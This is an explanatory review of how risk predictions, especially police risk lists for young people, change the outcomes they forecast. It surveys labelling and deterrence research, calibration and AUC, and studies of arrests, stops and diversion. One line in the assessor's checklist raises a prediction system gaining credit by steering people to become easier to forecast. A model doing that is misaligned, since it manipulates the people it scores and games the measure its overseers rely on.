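# When AI risk predictions change the behavior they are meant to predict

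## How a risk prediction can change its own outcome

A risk score is a statistical or machine-learning model's estimate of the chance of a stated future event for a person or place, such as a recorded offence within the next twelve months. Police forces, schools and banks use risk scores to decide whom to watch, help or refuse. This treatment may change how people behave, and officials who are paying closer attention may notice more of what those people do. Either way, the score has changed the outcome it was meant to forecast. Sociologists and economists have worked on this problem for about a century, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave it a formal theory within machine learning.

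Suppose a police force's model gives a 15-year-old boy a 30% chance of a recorded offence in the coming year. The force puts everyone who scores 25% or higher on a risk list, and an officer regularly visits each person on it. The boy is now flagged, meaning that officers treat him differently because of his score.

It helps to imagine a hundred boys like him. Left alone, 50 of them would commit some offence during the year and the police would find out about 30, which is where the 30% comes from. Once the visits begin, offending may rise, because the boys (or their teachers, or their friends' parents) come to think of them as criminals in the making. It may fall, because the boys expect to get caught or because the officer finds them something better to do. The boys may carry on exactly as before while the officer, who is now around more, sees more of it. Or the visits may make no difference.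 With invented figures:

| Effect of the visits | Boys who offend | Share the police detect | Boys with a recorded offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Offending rises | 67 | 60% | 40 |
| Offending falls | 33 | 60% | 20 |
| Police detect more of the same offending | 50 | 80% | 40 |

A police database contains only the figures in the last column. A count of 40 may mean that the visits pushed 17 more boys into crime, or that officers recorded more of the offending that was happening anyway. The effects can also cancel out in the recorded count. If the visits cut the number of offenders to 40 and raise detection to 75%, the police record 30 boys, the same number as without a list. The list then looks useless, although it kept ten boys from offending.

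A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it or acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the outcome less likely. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives online recommendations as an example of the self-fulfilling kind, since users click on whatever the model ranks highly, and traffic predictions as an example of the self-defeating kind, since drivers jam the recommended route. With the risk list, whether extra detection fulfils the prediction depends on how the force words the outcome. Extra detection fulfils a prediction that the boy will have a *recorded* offence, but not a prediction that he will offend.

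### What the accuracy figures measure

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random person with the outcome received a higher score than a random person without it.

Suppose a model scores five boys on their risk of a recorded offence. The two who go on to offend had scores of 80% and 40%, and the three who do not had scores of 50%, 20% and 10%. The average score is 40%, which matches two boys in five, so the scores are calibrated overall. Pairing each boy who offended with each boy who did not makes six pairs, and the boy who offended has the higher score in five of them. The AUC is therefore five sixths, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Halving every score would keep the order, and so the AUC, the same,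 but the average would fall to 20% and the scores would no longer be calibrated. Giving all five boys a score of 40% would make the overall calibration perfect but lower the AUC to 0.5 (ties count as half), because the scores would no longer distinguish between the boys.

Both figures compare scores with later outcomes, which the visits can affect. If the visits work, 20 of the hundred boys have a recorded offence instead of 30, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Some American school districts knowingly accept the same problem. They predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them, an example that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) takes from earlier work by Kim and Perdomo. The districts want these predictions to be wrong, which makes it awkward to judge the model by how often they come true.

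A risk score starts to have effects when someone learns of it or acts on it, and the effects depend on who that is. In a simplified example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. If the bank computed the same score but ignored it, the score would not raise the applicant's risk. The effects also depend on the threshold for acting. If police visit boys who score above 25%, a boy at 26% gets a visit and a boy at 24% does not, although the model barely distinguishes between them. A boy at 70% gets the same visit as the boy at 26%. Sending football coaches instead of police officers would also change the effect of the risk list, even if the model stayed the same.

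### Labels and threats

The idea that official attention can produce the offending it targets goes back at least to Frank Tannenbaum's *Crime and the Community* (1938). Tannenbaum described a process of "tagging, defining, identifying, segregating" that leads a young person to see himself as a criminal. He called this process the dramatisation of evil, according to KPU's *Sociological Theories of Crime*. Edwin Lemert later introduced terms that criminologists still use, distinguishing primary deviance, the ordinary rule-breaking of adolescence, from secondary deviance, which follows once others have labelled that rule-breaking "delinquent".

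A labelling effect is a rise in offending caused by being officially treated as an offender or a likely offender. Restivo and Lanier (2015), in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory*, describe three ways this might happen: the young person thinks worse of himself, he expects less from school and work (sometimes rightly, because schools and employers shut him out), or he starts spending more time with delinquent friends. They also report that the theory did badly in early tests, many of which used poor samples, and better in recent ones.

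Each of these routes depends on different people knowing about the label. A boy who has never heard of the risk list cannot think worse of himself because of it, but a head teacher who has heard of it can still exclude him. The theory developed around arrest, court and detention, which are reactions to something a young person has allegedly done, and a risk list may come before any of that. Defoe, Rap and Romer (2022), in *Adolescents' own views on their risk behaviors*, suggest that merely describing adolescents as risk-takers could prompt them to adopt a risk-taking identity or seek out risk-taking friends, but they offer this as a hypothesis that nobody had yet tested. Evidence about arrest applies to risk lists only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker the less the young person and those around him know about the list.

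Robert Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, he observed, do not influence its orbit. Merton worried most about the aftermath, in which the people who spread the false belief point to the collapse as proof that they were right all along. He called this a "reign of error". His main case was American trade unions that barred Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of most jobs, many had little choice but to take work during strikes. Merton's evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking was that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had let Black workers in.

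That is the right sort of evidence because it shows what happens when the treatment changes. Biggs (2011) makes this requirement explicit in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A belief about a person is self-fulfilling if someone acts on it, the action makes the person fit it, and a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The person must actually change. If the believer only perceives a change, as when a police force mistakes better detection for worse behavior, that is confirmation bias. Biggs also requires that at least one of those involved misunderstand the causal order. This suits depositors in a panic but is too narrow for assessing a risk list, because police visits that cause crime would cause just as much of it if the force knew their effect. Merton's condition that the belief be false at the start also fits risk scores badly, since no single boy's conduct can show that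 a score of 30% was wrong.

The rival view, deterrence, is older. Classical legal theorists wanted legislatures to fix penalties in advance so that would-be offenders could weigh the expected pain against the expected gain. A deterrence effect is a fall in offending caused by official attention or the threat of punishment. On this account, an officer's visit does good by reminding a boy that he may get caught. Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so much that it fails to come true, but only in a footnote, and Biggs remarks that it has attracted little attention since. The purpose of a crime-prevention list is to make its predictions fail in this way.

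Criminologists have long considered both views. Simply Psychology's *Social Reaction Theory (Criminology)* lists a 1972 article on labelling by Thorsell and Klemke with "reinforcement and deterrent?" in its title, and a 1993 article by Lawrence Sherman, *Defiance, deterrence, and irrelevance*. Both views can be true of people on the same list. Visits may deter one boy from offending and make another more likely to offend, and an average effect near zero is compatible with large effects on both.

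### Can a forecast that people react to still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, which would invalidate the forecast.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple account of both papers in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no influence because nobody hears them, from public predictions, which can change events. They then asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied prices, while Simon studied election polls, where a published lead may draw voters towards the leading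 candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that the strength of both effects is still disputed.

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters have some sympathy for underdogs, so the candidate loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 52.5% and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 52.5% would also be wrong, because the candidate would then get 53.75%. But if the pollster publishes 53.3%, the candidate loses about 1.7 points from 55% and gets 53.3%, so the forecast is correct even though it changed the result.

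Simon's argument shows that such a figure had to exist. A square graph can show why, with the published forecast along the bottom from 0 to 100% and the result up the side. The diagonal rising from the bottom left corner marks every point where forecast and result agree. A dot on the left edge shows the result that would follow a forecast of 0, and a dot on the right edge shows the result that would follow a forecast of 100%. The results for the forecasts in between form an unbroken line joining the two dots, and that line must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, the forecast comes true after publication. The argument needs only that results stay within bounds and that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

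The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but gives the forecaster little help in finding one. In the example, the correct figure would have been 60% if the voters had leaned towards the bandwagon by the same half point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they believe the forecast, and may never find out. This is less of a problem in his own model of groups in which many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. People in these groups learn from their mistakes, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets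 under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

A risk list with a threshold breaks Simon's second condition. If the visits in the example of the hundred boys work, 20% of visited boys might have a recorded offence, compared with 30% of unvisited boys. No single score for these boys would then be correct, however good the model, because a score of 25% or more leads to a visit and should have been 20%, while a score below 25% leads to no visit and should have been 30%.

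Adding randomness to the predictions can solve this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can always find calibrated predictions efficiently from data, even when outcomes change abruptly with the prediction. Here a model could give a randomly chosen half of the boys 24.9% and the other half 25%. The first half get no visits, and 30% of them have a recorded offence. The second half get visits, and 20% do. The rate across the whole group is 25%, almost exactly what the model predicted. The predictions are calibrated, but the force achieves this by choosing at random which boys get a visit that helps.

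Perdomo also argues that calibrated predictions can be bad, and shows that a model can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. At least one score must match the offending rate it produces, but several may. In a hypothetical town, police treatment based on the scores could affect boys so strongly that those scored at 10% offend at a rate of 10%, while the same boys would offend at a rate of 60% if scored at 60%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, so someone who checks only whether predictions match outcomes would accept either, even though the higher score leads to six times as many young offenders.

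### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone who runs or judges such a system therefore needs more than its accuracy figures. The questions below are listed in the order they need to be answered, because a mistake on an early one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Does flagging change what young people do? Theory allows a rise, a fall or neither, so only evidence can settle it.
2. Does flagging change what the police detect? Until this is known, a rise in recorded offences has at least two explanations.
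3. What did this particular system do to the people on its list? Results from elsewhere concern other treatments, other thresholds and other young people.
4. Does retraining settle? Retraining means fitting the model again on data produced while the previous version was in use. If the visits have pushed recorded offending from 30% to 40%, the next version will learn the 40%, and the force may respond to the higher scores with more visits.
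5. Does the system gain by steering people? A system that gets credit for accurate predictions can earn it by forecasting better, or by making people easier to forecast.
6. Who can stop it, and on what evidence would they have to act?

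## Finding out whether police attention changes what young people do

To find out whether flagging changes offending, a police force could score a few thousand young people, put a random half of the high scorers on its risk list, and ask all the high scorers a year later what offences they had committed. Most research on young people and the police instead covers street stops, arrests, cautions and court cases. None of the studies in this section tests the effect of a score by itself, but they can show how young people respond once official attention reaches them, as it would when an officer starts visiting the boys on the list.

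### Routes from a label to behavior, and from a threat

Wiley (2015), in *Arrested Development*, explains why the three routes in labelling theory (self-image, prospects and friends) should each depend on age. A child of 11 or 12 cares a great deal about the opinions of parents and teachers, who are likely to treat an arrest as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. By 16, friends' opinions matter more, and many of those friends will have broken the law themselves. The same arrest should therefore do more damage to the younger child's self-image.

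People other than schools and employers may also shut a boy out. Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, point out that the parents of well-behaved friends may ban him from their homes, and that a criminal record can later cost him housing and university places. The effects of early exclusion also have longer to build up, since a boy who starts doing badly at school at 12 has fewer options at 16. A boy who has been shut out may also look for company among people who will accept him, and they may offer him both opportunities to offend and approval for doing so. Wiley expected this last risk to be lower for younger children, because fewer of their classmates are delinquent yet.

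Police attention may also change behavior through the emotions it provokes. General strain theorists hold that stress makes people angry and unhappy, and that angry, unhappy people commit more crime. A frightening or humiliating stop could have this effect even if nobody else heard about it. Lawrence Sherman's defiance theory concerns reactions to punishment that seems unfair. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* (Besemer, Farrington and Bijleveld, 2017) summarizes the theory as saying that someone may take pride in offending more if he has weak ties to the authorities, thinks they are condemning him rather than his act, and refuses to feel ashamed.

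Police attention may instead deter young people from offending. Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, in which punishment discourages the person who receives it, from general deterrence, in which the prospect of punishment discourages everyone else. Stopping one boy may do both if his friends hear about it. Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, mention that people may also avoid the streets where police make stops, that officers may confiscate weapons, and that simply seeing more police may put people off.

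Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much each route contributes. They might estimate how much arrest increases the number of a boy's delinquent friends and how much such friends increase his offending, then multiply the two to get the part of the effect that runs through friends. In *The Unintended Consequences of being Stopped or Arrested*, Wiley, Slocum and Esbensen (2013) looked for such routes in four rounds of surveys of 2,127 middle-school students in seven cities. They matched students whom the police had stopped or arrested with similar students who had no police contact. Those with police contact later reported more delinquency. Social bonds, a deviant identity and delinquent friends accounted for only part of the difference.

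Wiley's later study covers arrests in grades 7 to 9. Seventh graders, who are mostly 12 or 13, became readier to excuse offending after an arrest, less committed to school, and more loyal to friends who got them into trouble. They also had more delinquent friends, and all these changes led to more delinquency. Only some of the changes linked arrest to delinquency among eighth and ninth graders, and they accounted for less of the effect. So the youngest students were not protected from the influence of delinquent friends, as Wiley had expected.

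However, Wiley measured the arrest and its supposed consequences in the same school year, so it is unclear which came first. A boy may have found delinquent friends in October and been arrested alongside them in March, in which case the friendships led to the arrest rather than resulted from it. This matters in practice because the remedy depends on how the harm occurs. If exclusion causes it, the force should keep its risk list away from schools. If distress causes it, confidentiality will not help much, and the force has to change what happens during the visit.

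### Why arrested youths are hard to compare with others

Police do not choose at random whom to arrest. *Implications of Deterrence and Labeling for Police/Juvenile Encounters* (1982), a review of the early research, concluded that officials treated juveniles more harshly when they were already more likely to reoffend, and that age and prior offences could not explain the difference. A simple comparison of reoffending rates will therefore make harsh treatment look harmful even if it has no effect, and may hide a deterrent effect. This seems to have happened in a study by Smith and Paternoster, cited by Motz and colleagues. Juveniles whom officials sent to court later offended more than those they diverted, and ordinary statistical controls did not remove the gap. It disappeared once Smith and Paternoster modelled how officials had chosen whom to send.

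Researchers have several ways of dealing with this problem, and each leaves something open:

| Design | What the researchers compare | What this rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Youths with police contact and similar youths without it | Differences that the researchers measured | Differences that they did not measure |
| Repeated surveys | Police contact at one time and offending some months later | Offending that merely came before the contact | Changes in a youth's life that bring both police contact and offending |
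| Twin pairs | A twin with a record and a twin without one | Shared upbringing and, in identical twins, genes | Whatever led only one twin into trouble |
| Borderline cases | Youths on charges that officials handle either way | Large differences in the seriousness of the charge | The official's reasons for choosing one way |
| Random assignment | Groups formed by lot | Prior differences of every kind, apart from chance | Officials who override the lot |

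All five designs have a further weakness if they measure arrests or convictions, because police may watch the two groups differently afterwards. Asking young people what they have done avoids this problem, although some will lie or forget.

The Crossroads Study used borderline cases to compare boys who were formally processed after a first arrest with boys who were not. *Health Service Utilization in Adolescents Following a First Arrest* describes how the research team searched five years of court records at three American sites for charges on which officials formally processed about half of first-time offenders (between 35% and 65%). The team then recruited boys aged 13 to 17 who had just been arrested for the first time on one of those charges. *A Within-Individual Examination of the Predictors of Gun Carrying During Adolescence* reports a sample of 1,216 boys and says that about 72% of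 those contacted agreed to take part. None of the boys had an earlier arrest, so differences in past arrests cannot distort the comparison, but differences in attitude still can, for example if an officer sent one boy to court because he was rude and let another go because he apologized. A police force that cannot assign treatment at random could apply the same idea to a risk list by comparing boys who score just above the threshold with boys who score just below it.

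### Twins, and boys who were surveyed every six months

Motz and colleagues used a study that has followed 2,232 British twins, born in 1994 and 1995, since they were five. At 18, the twins reported which of 13 kinds of delinquent behavior, from truancy and lying to robbery, they had engaged in over the past year. They reported about two kinds on average. The researchers compared twins who had been in contact with the justice system with their twin brothers or sisters who had not.

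The twin study's most trustworthy measure is an official caution or conviction before the age of 17, because it clearly came before the year for which the twins reported their delinquency. Those with such a record reported 2.3 more kinds of delinquency than those without. Controlling for earlier behavior, ability and schooling reduced the gap to 1.1, and comparing twins within the same family reduced it to 0.7. So existing differences between young people who get a record and those who don't explain about 70% of the original gap, and the effect of the record itself explains at most 30%. Among identical twins the estimate was also 0.7, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 1.5.

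The effects of a night in custody (1.6 within families) and of an anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO (3.0), were larger. ASBOs resembled a risk list more closely than arrests did. They were civil orders that publicly marked someone as likely to cause trouble, and a neighbour's complaint could start the process. But only 11 pairs of twins with complete data differed in whether they had received one. The interviewers also asked whether the twins had *ever* received an ASBO or spent a night in custody, so for some of them the offending may have come first. Besides labelling a young person, an ASBO could ban them from certain places, and breaking it could lead to prosecution.

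The twins with a record may have been more delinquent than their co-twins because the record made them more delinquent, or because it frightened their co-twins into behaving better. To distinguish these explanations, Motz and colleagues predicted each twin's delinquency at 18 from his or her delinquency at 12. The twins without a record were about as delinquent as predicted, and those with a record were more delinquent than predicted, which points to a labelling effect.

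The comparison still has two weaknesses. The last measure of behavior before the record dates from age 12. If one twin started stealing at 14, that would explain both the caution at 15 and the stealing at 17 without a labelling effect. The researchers also dropped 69 people whose first caution or conviction came after they turned 17, because its timing was ambiguous. This removed late starters from the group without an early record, which may have made that group look better behaved than it was and so enlarged the apparent effect. An earlier study of American twins by Nedelec and Silver, which Motz and colleagues discuss, found no link between police contact and later offending. That study had about half as many pairs and measured offending at least six years after the contact.

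Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues (2019), in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops*, studied a much lighter kind of police contact. They surveyed boys at six high schools in heavily policed neighbourhoods of a large city in the southern United States every six months from 2013 to 2015. Almost all of the 645 boys in the analysis were Black, Latino or multiracial, and 40% reported being stopped at least once during the two years. Each stop predicted an increase in delinquency of 0.10 standard deviations six months later (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). The link remained after 12 and 18 months.

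Distress explained a small part of the link between stops and later delinquency. Boys who had been stopped more often reported more stress, anxiety and depression at the next survey, and distressed boys reported more delinquency at the survey after that. On the raw scale, the direct path from stops to delinquency was 0.05 and the path through distress was 0.01. Multiplying the reported values for the two steps through distress, 0.05 and 0.04, gives only 0.002.

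If the police mainly stopped boys who were already misbehaving, the result would be suspect. Del Toro and colleagues answer that delinquency did not predict later stops, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. In a simpler model without distress, the estimated effect of delinquency on later stops was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.08, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and gives reason to suspect a link. Boys can also change between surveys. A boy who starts spending his evenings on the street will meet more police and have more chances to offend, so stops and delinquency could rise together even if neither causes the other.

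Only 158 of the 645 boys took part in all four surveys, and the researchers had already excluded 637 others who had answered less than a quarter of the questions. Those who left after the first survey had reported more stops and more delinquency than those who stayed. The results are therefore least informative about the boys whom the police stop most, who are also the most likely to end up on a risk list.

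### How stops can reduce crime while stopped people offend more

Petersen and colleagues combined 40 studies of pedestrian stops, 33 of them American. Some compared places and others compared people, and the results seem to conflict. Areas where police made more stops had 13% less crime than comparison areas, and crime also fell by 7% in the surrounding streets, so it had not simply moved there. But people the police had stopped reported more crime and delinquency than people they had not, by 0.30 standard deviations, or 15%. With a gap of that size, the average stopped person reports more than about 62% of the others do. Stopped people also had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and thought worse of the police.

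Both results can be true because they concern different people. Suppose 1,000 young people in a district commit 1,000 offences a year. The police begin a campaign and stop 100 of them, who then commit 115 offences instead of 100 because of the distress or the label. Seeing more police deters the other 900, who commit 755 offences instead of 900. The total falls by 13%, to 870, because general deterrence outweighs the increase among those who were stopped.

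The same findings would fit a milder explanation. The 100 might commit 95 offences after the campaign, and the other 900 might commit 775. The total is again 870, and stopped people again offend more than the others (0.95 offences each, compared with 0.86). In this case the campaign has reduced offending in both groups, but by less among the people the police stopped. A study that compares stopped people with their neighbours during the campaign cannot distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need to know how much the stopped people would have offended without the campaign.

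A third possibility is that the stops had no effect on the people stopped, and that police stopped people who were already offending more. Petersen and colleagues warn that the studies of individuals often could not show whether the stop or the offending came first. Only one of the 40 studies was a randomized trial. The researchers also note that other tactics, such as concentrating patrols on crime hot spots, have produced larger reductions in crime on better evidence, often without these apparent harms to individuals.

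The area result is less reassuring about risk lists than it first seems. A campaign of stops deters people who never get stopped, because they can see it. Visits to particular boys' homes are hard for others to see, so they provide little general deterrence to offset any harm they do to the boys.

### What happened when chance decided

In the 1970s a large Californian police department let researchers randomly assign how it would handle 306 juveniles after an arrest. *Recidivism Rates of Diverted Juvenile Offenders* (Lincoln, Teilmann and colleagues, 1977) reported the results. Malcolm Klein, a co-author, published a better-known article in 1986. It appears to be about the same experiment, because the summary in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Labeling Theory in a Police Diversion Project* lists the same ways of handling a case.

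Officers released some of the juveniles without further action, referred some to a counselling agency, and petitioned the juvenile court to deal with others. They also referred a fourth group, but paid the agency $50 for providing at least six sessions and another $150 if the client avoided arrest for six months.

| | Released | Referred | Referred, agency paid | Sent to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
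| Juveniles assigned | 81 | 88 | 55 | 82 |
| Rearrested within 15 months | 37% | 45% | 58% | 62% |
| Average rearrests, adjusted for prior record | 0.85 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| Juveniles interviewed | 28 | 33 | 24 | 30 |
| Average offences they reported | 50 | 47 | 55 | 54 |

The court group had more than twice as many rearrests as the released group, even after adjusting for the fact that some officers had cheated by sending too many juveniles with prior records to court. In interviews, however, the court group reported only 8% more offences than the released group, which suggests that a labelling effect does not explain the difference in arrests. Lincoln and colleagues concluded that the juveniles behaved much the same whatever the police did with them, but were more likely to get caught if the authorities were already watching them.

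That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers managed to interview only 115 of the 306 juveniles. With about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate change in behavior. The juveniles sent to the paid agencies never went to court for the original offence, and the agencies had a financial reason to keep them out of trouble, yet they had as many rearrests as the court group. A police force that sees its risk list as a way to offer help should not assume that the help is harmless.

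*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 similar experiments, with 7,304 juveniles. Each trial compared formal processing by the justice system with either simple release or diversion to a service such as family counselling. Only two took place outside the United States, and three quarters dated from before 1990. In 27 of the trials, researchers used official records to count how many juveniles offended again.

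The percentages below are converted from the review's effect sizes, assuming that 50% of the juveniles who received the alternative reoffended. A figure above 50% therefore means that processing increased reoffending.

| Trials | Number | Reoffending after formal processing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at first follow-up | 27 | 55% | 49–61% |
| Alternative was simple release | 14 | 52% | 47–58% |
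| Alternative included a service | 13 | 57% | 47–67% |
| Nobody had a prior record | 3 | 36% | 21–55% |
| Up to a third had a prior record | 9 | 53% | 41–64% |
| One to two thirds had a prior record | 2 | 63% | 55–71% |
| More than two thirds had a prior record | 8 | 63% | 51–73% |

At the longest follow-up, usually about a year, the overall figure was 57%, with a range of 52% to 62%. This is good evidence that going to court did not deter these juveniles from further offending, on average, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. If being labeled by the court causes the harm, juveniles sent to court should do worse even than those who were simply released, but that difference was only about two percentage points. The gap was larger where the alternative included a service, which may itself have helped. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had developed their own diversion program,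 ran 12 of the trials and found a clear disadvantage to going to court (about 59% on the same scale). In the other trials, the disadvantage almost vanished (51%).

Petrosino and colleagues argue that processing changed behavior and not just detection, because processed juveniles also admitted to more offences in the five trials that measured self-reported offending. The average difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.40. For one of the five, Klein's trial, the review reports a statistically significant increase in self-reported offending, whereas Lincoln and colleagues had found none. The review's margin of error for that trial implies that about 160 juveniles in the two groups it compares gave interviews. Almost exactly that many had been released by the police or sent to court, but only 58 of them had given interviews by 1977. Either a later round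 of interviews reached nearly everyone, or Petrosino and colleagues counted juveniles whom nobody had interviewed, in which case the corrected result would not be significant.

Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police‐initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, studied an earlier decision, when police warn a young person or refer him to services instead of charging him. They found 19 evaluations, 13 of them randomized. If 50% of young people who are processed normally reoffend, the combined result implies that 44% of those the police divert will. The randomized comparisons with the fewest signs of bias gave nearly the same answer, about 45%, with a much narrower margin of error. The review also found no reliable difference between a warning alone and a warning with a referral to services, which is evidence against the idea that the services explain the whole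 advantage of diversion.

The two reviews agree closely on the size of the effect, but they probably share several trials from the 1970s, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both also rely on official records. Wilson and colleagues preferred arrests to self-reports in their main analysis to make the trials easier to compare. If police watch a young person more closely once he has been to court, diversion will look successful even if nobody behaves any better.

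These trials also differ from a risk list because they tested what happens when officials do *less* than usual with juveniles who had already come to the attention of the police. A risk list leads officials to do more than usual, often with young people they would otherwise have left alone, which criminologists call net-widening. For these young people, a friendly visit may be worse than no visit, even if it is better than a court summons. Petrosino and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not support creating diversion programs for juveniles whom the system would not have processed anyway.

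These trials also cannot rule out general deterrence. The juveniles who went to court and those who did not lived in the same towns and knew the same rumours about what happens to people who get caught. If a town stopped prosecuting young people, others might start to offend, and no trial of this kind would detect it. The case for deterrence therefore rests mostly on the evidence about areas, where police activity is visible to everyone. For the individuals who receive the attention, the average effect ranges from none to a modest increase in offending. Huizinga and Henry reached much the same conclusion in an earlier review of arrests and sanctions, which Motz and colleagues quote.

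### Who reacts most

The observational studies suggest that younger children react most strongly to police contact. Wiley found that arrest was associated with a 132% increase in delinquency among seventh graders and a 55% increase among ninth graders. Del Toro and colleagues also found a stronger link between police stops and later delinquency among boys who were first stopped at a younger age.

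Percentages can exaggerate such a difference because younger children usually offend less. An increase from 1.0 to 2.3 offences is 130%, while an increase from 3.0 to 4.7 is 57% but adds more offences. Selection bias may also be worse at younger ages. Arrest is rare at 12, so a 12-year-old who has been arrested probably differs from his classmates in more ways than an arrested 15-year-old does, including ways that no survey measures.

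Family background may matter too. Besemer and colleagues used data on 411 boys from a working-class part of London, born in 1953 and 1954. Men convicted between the ages of 19 and 26 reported more offending between 27 and 32 than men who were not, even after allowing for how much they had offended at 15 to 18. This labelling effect appeared only among men whose parents also had convictions. The researchers see this as cumulative disadvantage, in which a label does most harm to people who already have the fewest resources. The men were adults when they were convicted, so the finding may not carry over to a police visit at 15. If it does, a risk score that uses family convictions would select the people whom official attention harms most.

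The results on prior records are the most puzzling. Formal processing looked worst for juveniles with records, and in the three trials restricted to first-time offenders it seemed to reduce reoffending, from 50% to about 36%. Labelling theorists would expect the first official label to do the most damage instead, because someone with five arrests has little reputation left to lose. The range for the three first-offender trials includes both a large benefit and a small harm, and Petrosino and colleagues treat the result as a reason to run a new trial. Del Toro and colleagues found that stops predicted later delinquency about equally well whatever the boys had done before.

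This uncertainty matters for risk lists because a model can flag a boy who has never been arrested. The three trials with first-time offenders come closest to his situation, and their results tend to support deterrence. But he may also resemble the younger boys in the studies that tend to support labelling. A police force that flags such boys cannot tell from this research whether its visits will make them more or less likely to offend.

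## Separating changed behavior from changed detection

After a first arrest, a young person is more likely to face a second, either because they offend more or because the police catch more of their offences. *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (Liberman, Kirk and Kim, 2014) estimated the two effects separately by combining a long-running study of young people in Chicago with official arrest records. Of the 1,249 young people in the study, 58 were first arrested during it. The researchers matched 43 of them with 126 youths who had not been arrested but had similar personal traits, families, friends and neighbourhoods.

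A first arrest increased both later offending and later arrests. The effect on arrests was substantially larger and largely independent of the effect on offending, so most of the extra arrests apparently did not come from extra crime. Liberman and colleagues attribute them to secondary sanctioning, in which an earlier official label makes the authorities more likely to catch or punish someone again for the same behavior.

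Forty-three arrested youths are too few to estimate the size of either effect precisely. In *Under the Radar or Under Arrest*, Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample from the Californian site of the Crossroads Study. They compared 532 boys who had just been arrested for the first time with 99 boys who admitted to similar offences but had never been arrested. They interviewed both groups twice, six months apart, and weighted the answers to balance the groups on two dozen characteristics.

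| What happened after the first arrest | Reported a theft or property offence at the second interview | Reported violence | Rearrested between interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 42% | 37% | 0% |
| Light sanction, then dismissal | 23% | 30% | 14% |
| Diversion | 33% | 36% | 19% |
| Court-ordered probation | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| Formal court judgment | 39% | 53% | 23% |

The 106 boys who received a light sanction, such as writing a letter of apology, reported less theft than the 99 boys who had never been arrested. Yet police rearrested 15 of the 106 and arrested none of the 99. An assessor who looked only at arrests would conclude that the light sanction had failed, but the boys' own accounts suggest that they were behaving better.

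The gap in arrests remained after Beardslee and colleagues controlled for what the boys said they had done. Its size is very uncertain, since the margin of error for the lightly sanctioned boys runs from 1.5 to more than 400 times the odds of arrest. Some of the gap may also have existed before the first arrest. The researchers chose the comparison boys because nobody had caught them, and some of them may have been more careful or lived on streets with fewer police.

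### What a model trained on police records predicts

The chance of a recorded offence is the chance of offending multiplied by the chance that the police record it (50% times 60% for the hundred boys in the earlier example). A model trained on police records estimates only the product. If police are twice as likely to notice offences by boys from one estate, the model will treat living there as a sign of twice the risk.

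The Dutch police tool ProKid shows how easily changed behavior and changed detection get confused. It uses police data to identify young people at elevated risk of violent or property crime. Wientjes, Delsing and colleagues (2017) developed it on data about 31,769 adolescents and tested it on 39,977 young people who had been in contact with the Amsterdam police in 2011. The AUC was 0.83 to 0.84 for violent offences and 0.82 to 0.83 for property offences. *Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records* concludes that ProKid accurately identifies youths at risk of future offending, but the outcome tested was whether the police later registered the young person as a suspect.

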